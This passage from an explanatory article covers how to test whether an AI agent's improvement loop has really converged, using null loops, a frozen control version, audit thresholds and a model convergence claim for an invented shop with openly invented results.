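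That possibility is realistic. The curve for the unfiltered loop that Corrêa and colleagues ran for comparison also rose and levelled off, which on its own would have suggested that the loop had succeeded and converged.

A null loop also shows how often the release test accepts useless updates, which should be about one in 20 if the test has a 5% false positive rate. The operator should run this loop on simulated users or a small group of volunteers, because its changes aren't expected to help customers.

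### How to word a convergence claim

A useful claim of convergence specifies the target, margin, population and period, as well as the conditions that would require a new assessment. "The agent has converged" includes none of these. Salesforce is more specific because it makes convergence conditional on stable standards, but it doesn't report how much better the generator could still become or how many faults remained.

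The invented shop could support a fuller claim by keeping a frozen control version for a quarter. With 5% of the traffic over 13 weeks, the control would handle 6,500 sessions, just enough for an audit with a 2-point margin. The comparison would measure the loop's average gain over the quarter, so the shop would have to state its claim as an average. A steady improvement that reached 2 points in the last week would average only about 1 point.

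The shop also needs to notice when the claim no longer holds. A monthly audit of 300 sessions could trigger a new assessment if more than 75 failed. At a true failure rate of 20%, this would happen by chance in fewer than 2% of audits. If the rate rose to 30%, a single audit would almost certainly detect the increase.

With invented results, the shop's claim might read:

> Between 1 April and 30 June, our weekly improvement loop raised the share of customer problems solved by less than 2 percentage points on average, compared with a copy of the agent frozen on 1 April. We estimate the gain at 0.4 points (95% interval −1.0 to 1.8). If the true gain was zero, the comparison had about an 80% chance of ruling out a 2-point gain. The comparison covers all English-language requests about orders, returns and refunds. Reviewers checked 6,400 random sessions from each group against payment and delivery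 records, without knowing which version of the agent was used or how the customer reacted. About one problem in five remained unsolved, and we do not claim that this is the best achievable result. We will reassess if we change the returns policy, the agent's tools or the underlying model, or if more than 75 of the 300 sessions in a monthly audit are failures.
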